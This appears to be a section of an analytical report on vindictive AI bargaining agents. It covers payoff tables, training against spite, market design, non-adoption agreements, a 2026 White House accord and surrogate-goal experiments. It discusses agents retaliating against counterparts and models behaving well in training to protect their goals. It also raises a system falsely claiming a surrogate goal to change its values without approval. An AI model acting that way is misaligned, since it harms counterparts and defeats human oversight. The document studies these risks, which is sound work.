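Macé and colleagues expect others to react only weakly to changes in how spiteful an agent is. This is their answer to the objection that competitors would offer worse deals to AI systems that had been made less spiteful. They argue that others may not know what determines an agent's preferences, or may already have committed to a way of bargaining that doesn't depend on them. A developer could address the lack of knowledge by publishing how it trained its agent, but that wouldn't change commitments others had already made.

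If they are right, a party gains less by adopting the disposition and loses less by going without it. Suppose that only a fraction *w* of agents react to the other side's disposition. When a vindictive agent meets a plain one, a plain agent that reacts gives way, and a vindictive agent that reacts takes 7 units from the plain one. Agents that don't react split evenly in these meetings, and two vindictive agents still fight with probability *q*. A lone adopter then gains 2*w*, and a plain agent facing a vindictive one loses 2*w* compared with an even split. Everyone adopts only if *q* is below 2*w*/9.

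| Share of agents that react | Gain to a lone adopter | Fight risk below which everyone adopts | Share that adopts at a 10% fight risk | Average payoff at a 10% fight risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 22% | 100% | 4.10 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 11% | 100% | 4.10 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 4% | 44% | 4.82 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 2% | 22% | 4.96 |

At a fight risk of 10%, a moderately weak reaction changes nothing, because half the usual gain is still enough to make everyone adopt. A very weak reaction removes most of the loss. It also makes the installation cost matter more, since a lone adopter gains only 0.2 units per deal and so benefits only if training costs little.

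The table assumes that a vindictive agent accepts an even split when the other side doesn't react. If the agent instead regards any share below 70% as a wrong, it will fight, and adopting it among plain agents benefits its principal only if at least 82% of them give way. A principal that overestimates how strongly others will react could then do very badly, because its agent would retaliate against others who didn't know to fear it.

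Macé and colleagues offer no measurements to support their expectation, and reactions probably vary with the setting. Where reactions are weak, some of the other restraints would be weaker too. Partners who don't notice that an agent is vindictive won't refuse to deal with it, and a bully that doesn't notice resistance won't hold back. Fights between copies and harm to users don't depend on what outsiders notice, so a developer has to take them into account either way.

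## Can developers or regulators stop the spread by design or agreement?

Where self-interest doesn't keep parties from adopting vindictive agents, developers could train agents to be less vindictive, and marketplaces could change their rules to make vindictiveness less profitable. The parties could also agree not to use vindictive agents, or accept that they will spread and make the resulting fights less destructive. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

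### Training agents to be less spiteful

Macé and colleagues propose that developers train agents by scoring them on how well they do instead of on whether they beat each other, and by giving them some credit for others' gains. They also propose searching for situations that provoke an agent into conflict and penalising spiteful behaviour there during training.

Even a small competitive element in the score can reward an agent for refusing a profitable deal. Suppose a purchasing agent's score in training is its own company's saving minus *w* times the other company's saving. If the other company offers it $10,000 out of $100,000, refusing scores zero and accepting scores 10,000 − 90,000*w*, so training rewards refusal when *w* exceeds 1/9. A developer that gives credit for others' gains has to bring the net weight below 1/9, but it need not reach zero.

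A developer can replace zero-sum training games with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm, and remove games like Chicken, where aggression makes the other side back down. If a model learns by imitating people, the developer can filter out examples of revenge and tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in a conflict. Macé and colleagues make an exception for safety methods that set AI systems against each other, such as debate.

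How long such changes last depends on how training forms a model's goals, which researchers don't yet understand well. If early habits become lasting goals, a developer has to prevent spite early and predict which habits will survive. If only the final scoring rule and the model's built-in tendencies matter, the effects of early training fade, but a less competitive rule still helps. In either case, a model that already has goals may behave well in training just to protect them. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers can reduce spite in such a model.

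They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than harm, even though others may offer a less spiteful system somewhat worse deals. They also expect these measures to matter most for systems whose goals have already diverged from human ones, and people have less reason to mind if those systems get worse deals.

Training is mainly a remedy for vindictiveness that nobody intended. A company whose purchasing agent is vindictive by design would lose by removing the disposition while everyone else keeps it. In the ten-unit game with a fight risk of 10%, its payoff would drop from 4.1 units to 3. The company could limit the loss by training its agent to refuse unfair offers without taking revenge afterwards. But a developer that wants a vindictive agent has no reason to make any of these training changes, and could do the opposite to produce one.

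### Marketplaces where toughness doesn't pay

A marketplace can influence dispositions without inspecting any agent. In *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, Heifetz and colleagues study how intervening before, during or after a trade changes which dispositions are profitable. Their main example, in dollar terms, is like the machine sale described earlier, except that the buyer and seller each submit a sealed bid and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is higher.

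Even plain agents shade their bids here: buyers offer less than the machine is worth to them, and sellers ask for more. They therefore trade only when it is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. Selection then favours buyers who undervalue the machine by $10 and sellers who overvalue it by $10. As these agents spread, the chance of a trade falls from 28% to 18%, and the pair's average combined gain per meeting falls from $14.06 to $10.80.

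The table shows the effects of several interventions. The combined gains are net of any rewards, because the parties pay for them through a tax. The row for the $16.67 reward was calculated using the paper's formulas.

| Intervention | Toughness of each agent | Combined gain per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $10.80 |
| After trade: $16.67 to each side for a completed deal | $13.33 | $14.93 |
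| After trade: $33.33 to each side for a completed deal | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| During trade: allow only deals that create at least $50 | $0 | $8.33 |
| Before trade: each side starts with half of the machine | $0 | $16.67 |

If agents could not become tougher, a reward of $16.67 to each side would be enough to secure every worthwhile trade. But a reward gives the parties more to fight over, which makes toughness more profitable. The designer has to double the reward to get the same result, and agents end up tougher than they were without it.

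Blocking deals that create less than $50 in value removes toughness entirely but leaves the parties poorer than they were with it. A regulator that judged its success by how few tough agents remained would choose this rule and make everyone worse off.

Joint ownership avoids this trade-off. Each side bids for the whole machine, and the higher bidder buys out the other's half at a price based on the average of the two bids. An agent that might turn out to be either the buyer or the seller doesn't know which way to exaggerate, so toughness no longer benefits it. Unequal shares can also help. By the paper's formula, giving the buyer a quarter of the machine at the start reduces each agent's toughness to about $2.40.

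A similar case for AI agents, not taken from the paper, is a computing cluster that two companies both want to use. If one company owns it, its agent gains by overstating the cluster's value, and the other company's agent gains by understating it. A platform could instead give each company half the hours and let each agent bid for the other company's half. By contrast, a platform that waived its commission on completed deals to encourage agreement might attract tougher agents.

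These results apply less directly to revenge, because the agents in the model have a distorted sense of value and do no harm once a deal has failed. Joint ownership also makes little sense when one company built the goods to sell. In that case, a platform could hold both the goods and the payment until each side has delivered, which would remove the main temptation to cheat and some of the means of retaliating.

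### An agreement not to adopt

Suppose the parties in the ten-unit game play repeatedly and agree to keep plain agents. They also agree that if anyone adopts a vindictive agent, everyone will switch to one permanently. Each party earns 5 per round while the agreement lasts. A party that breaks it earns 7 per round until the others find out, and 5 − 9*q* per round after that.

Let *δ* be the discount factor, which is how much a party values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If the others discover cheating after *n* rounds, a party does better to keep the agreement when

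*δ*ⁿ ≥ 2 / (2 + 9*q*).

This formula holds for fight risks up to 22%, where universal adoption is an equilibrium. At a risk of 40%, the threat to adopt isn't credible, because a party that faces vindictive agents does better to keep its own agents plain. The parties can still expect to return to the mixture in which 56% adopt.

| Fight risk | Payoff per round after the agreement collapses | Discount factor needed if discovery takes one round | Discount factor needed if discovery takes four rounds |
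|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.82 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 4.10 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 3.20 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 3.89 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Companies that deal with each other every month can easily have a discount factor of 0.69. If they are otherwise patient, they can tolerate a 31% chance that each round will be the last. At a fight risk of 2%, they can tolerate only an 8% chance. Mild dispositions are harder to ban than dangerous ones because the parties have less to fear from universal adoption when fights are rare.

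Permanent collapse is a harsh response to what may have been a false alarm, so the parties might prefer a temporary collapse. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a fight risk of 10%, three rounds of universal adoption are enough to deter a party from cheating for one round. At a fight risk of 2%, 18 rounds are needed.

A violation is hard to hide completely, because a vindictive agent wins concessions only from agents that know it is vindictive. But a plain agent may give way without telling its principal, who sees only slightly worse results at the end of the quarter and could attribute them to better bargaining by the other side. A cheat might therefore go on collecting 7 units for several rounds.

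The agreement also has to cover enough of the market. Suppose the fight risk is 10%, other signatories discover cheating after one round, and outsiders with vindictive agents account for some share of every signatory's dealings. The discount factor required to sustain the agreement is 0.69 with no outsiders, 0.78 if they make up 20% of dealings, and 0.94 if they make up 40%. Above 45%, a signatory does better to leave, however patient it is. An agreement among a few large developers could therefore fail if many users can train open models themselves.

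The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which, if one firm convincingly commits to developing AI more slowly and safely, its competitors slow down too. In the ten-unit game, however, one developer's unconditional promise to stay plain makes vindictiveness more attractive to the others, because it guarantees them someone who will give way. A developer that wants others to hold back should promise to stay plain only as long as they do.

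### Making restraint believable

Any such promise has to be credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't attack first. Its distinctions between kinds of cost also apply to developers.

Spending money up front does little to show that a developer will keep its promise. A developer could fund a large team to study peaceful bargaining, but one that planned to cheat would gladly spend the same amount to be trusted. A penalty only for breaking the promise is more convincing, because it gives the developer a reason to keep it. The penalty could be damage to its reputation or the loss of a deposit held by a third party.

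In the ten-unit game, cheating brings in 2 extra units per deal. A developer that expects to complete 10,000 deals before anyone notices would need to deposit at least 20,000 units, or 80,000 if it has only a one-in-four chance of being caught. These figures ignore what it loses when the agreement collapses. The deposit must also stay in place, because a developer that gets it back can then cheat without forfeiting it. For governments, Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips housed abroad as the deposit. The owner could keep using them remotely but would lose them if it broke the agreement.

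They identify two further difficulties, power shift and type shift. In a power shift, a penalty that seems large today may look trivial to an actor that AI has since made far richer or stronger. In a type shift, an actor that sincerely intends restraint may change its mind or its leadership. A developer can change owners, and even if it doesn't, it will replace its models every few months.

Verification is also hard, because others would have to believe both that the agents they know about lack the disposition and that the developer has no hidden agents that have it. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so testing the original model may reveal little about the version in use.

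Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer's models should behave. They think this would have some value as a signal even if people could get around it fairly easily. A developer could similarly write that its agents may refuse a deal or end a relationship, but may not harm a counterpart when the harm serves no further purpose. Outsiders could then compare the agents' behaviour with a public standard.

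The reported provisions of the White House accord of September 2026 do not set such a standard. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main commitments: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls are to cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but retaliation is not among the areas named.

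*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It does not bind users who write their own instructions. Its general aim is that technology "behaves as intended", which would exclude agents that become vindictive by accident but not those that developers make vindictive on purpose. A separate commitment to prevent models from hacking would rule out that form of revenge whatever the motive.

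The accord could lead to more specific measures. Its signatories plan to meet to set standards and best practices, and the text allows that its steps might later become law. A new federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Finding out how individual developers' specifications and national AI laws treat retaliation would require checking each document.

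Older laws may help limit the spread of vindictive dispositions even if they do not mention them. Heifetz and colleagues point to the American doctrine of unconscionability, under which courts refuse to enforce extremely one-sided contracts. Such a rule limits how much an agent can gain by making threats. If the fight risk were 15% and a vindictive agent could take only 6 units from a plain one instead of 7, adoption would fall from 100% to 74% and the average payoff would rise from 3.65 to 4.26. But a court would probably not regard a 70% to 30% split as extreme, so a marketplace would have to set a stricter limit itself.

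### Making fights less destructive

The remaining approach, a safe Pareto improvement, lets parties keep their vindictive agents. It changes how agents bargain or fight in a way that leaves no party worse off, however they would have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties about to go to war over territory. They could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as the war would, but without the fighting.

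In the main example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. The first principal prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2. Each principal gains 3 from a meeting in its preferred slot and 1 from a meeting in the other's. Slot 3 gives each of them 1, and if the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both get nothing. Two stubborn assistants will each insist on their own principal's preferred slot. But if both also follow a rule to meet in slot 3 when they clash, each principal gets 1, the same as it would have got by conceding.

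The parties might still disagree about which fallback to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with programs that can read each other's code. Each program checks whether the other is also willing to renegotiate, and if not, it bargains as it otherwise would have. If both are willing, they work out what would happen without renegotiation. If that outcome is wasteful, each program lists the alternatives it would accept, and this list can depend on the other program's code. If the lists overlap, a shared rule selects an outcome that is on both. If they don't, the wasteful outcome stands.

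The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, neither party has a reason to reject a version of this program that guarantees each side at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome (one that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other). In the meeting example, that payoff is 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, describes the condition as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands.

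A party can safely offer such a fallback because it gives the other side no more than conceding would have, unless the other side was already going to get more. The other side therefore has no new reason to hold out. The guarantee can't be strengthened in general, since the paper shows that parties may fail to agree on anything better.

The proof assumes that programs can read each other's code exactly and that nobody treats a program worse for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that an otherwise indifferent party will choose to accept more alternatives. Where programs can make commitments that depend on each other's code, those commitments may also reduce the demand for vindictiveness. A supplier whose payment is released automatically on delivery doesn't need a vengeful agent to deter a customer from cheating.

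In the ten-unit game, a party that concedes gets 3, so a fallback of this kind would raise the payoff of a fight from −4 to 3. With a fight risk of 40%, two vindictive agents then average 4.2 instead of 1.4. Adopting a vindictive disposition is now the better choice even against another vindictive agent, so everyone adopts one. Clashes rise from 12% to 40% of meetings, but each does much less damage, so the average payoff still rises from 3.89 to 4.2.

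Cheaper fights don't always help once we count their effect on adoption:

| Fight risk | Average payoff if a fight leaves each party with −4 | Average payoff if a fight leaves each party with 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.10 | 4.80 |
| 40% | 3.89 | 4.20 |
| 47% | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| 90% | 4.51 | 3.20 |

When two vindictive agents almost always fight, most parties keep plain agents to avoid a ruinous conflict. Removing that danger leads every party to adopt vindictive agents. A change that is safe for any given set of agents can therefore still leave the parties worse off, because it affects which agents they choose.

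Making fights less damaging may also encourage parties to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to insurance making people careless, and expects parties to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if it doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. In the ten-unit game, a plain agent that can fall back on 3 whenever it clashes with a vindictive one has nothing to lose by refusing to give way. The figures in the table are for the case where the fallback applies only between two vindictive agents and plain agents continue to concede.

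Vindictive agents may not want the fallback either. Suppose an agent values each unit the other side loses as much as *a* units of its own. It then rates a fight at −4 + 4*a* and the fallback at 3 − 3*a*, so it prefers to fight if *a* is greater than 1. Both principals would be better off with the fallback, so they have to install it as a rule that overrides their agents' desire for revenge.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement redirects threats toward something harmless. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a company unless the company leaves a local market. The company could give its agent a surrogate goal by making it care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival carries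 out the threat, the company suffers no harm.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and checked whether a model was as likely to give in to one as to the other. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a three-step method. The model first decides whether the threat is to burn money, if so rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

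The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models were old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. The experiment didn't test whether a rival would believe the surrogate goal was real and switch its threats to that goal.

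A vindictive rival might be especially hard to redirect. If it wants to frustrate the agent that wronged it, burning money that the agent cares about could satisfy it. But that harmless substitute won't satisfy a rival that wants the company behind the agent to suffer.

Developers could also block these methods by accident. A rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval is a sensible precaution, but the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that it would stop a system from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis when it couldn't reach anyone. The group suggests an exception for that case, but a system that wanted to change its values for other reasons could claim to be adopting a surrogate goal. A developer could avoid relying on the exception by installing and testing the surrogate goal before releasing the agent.
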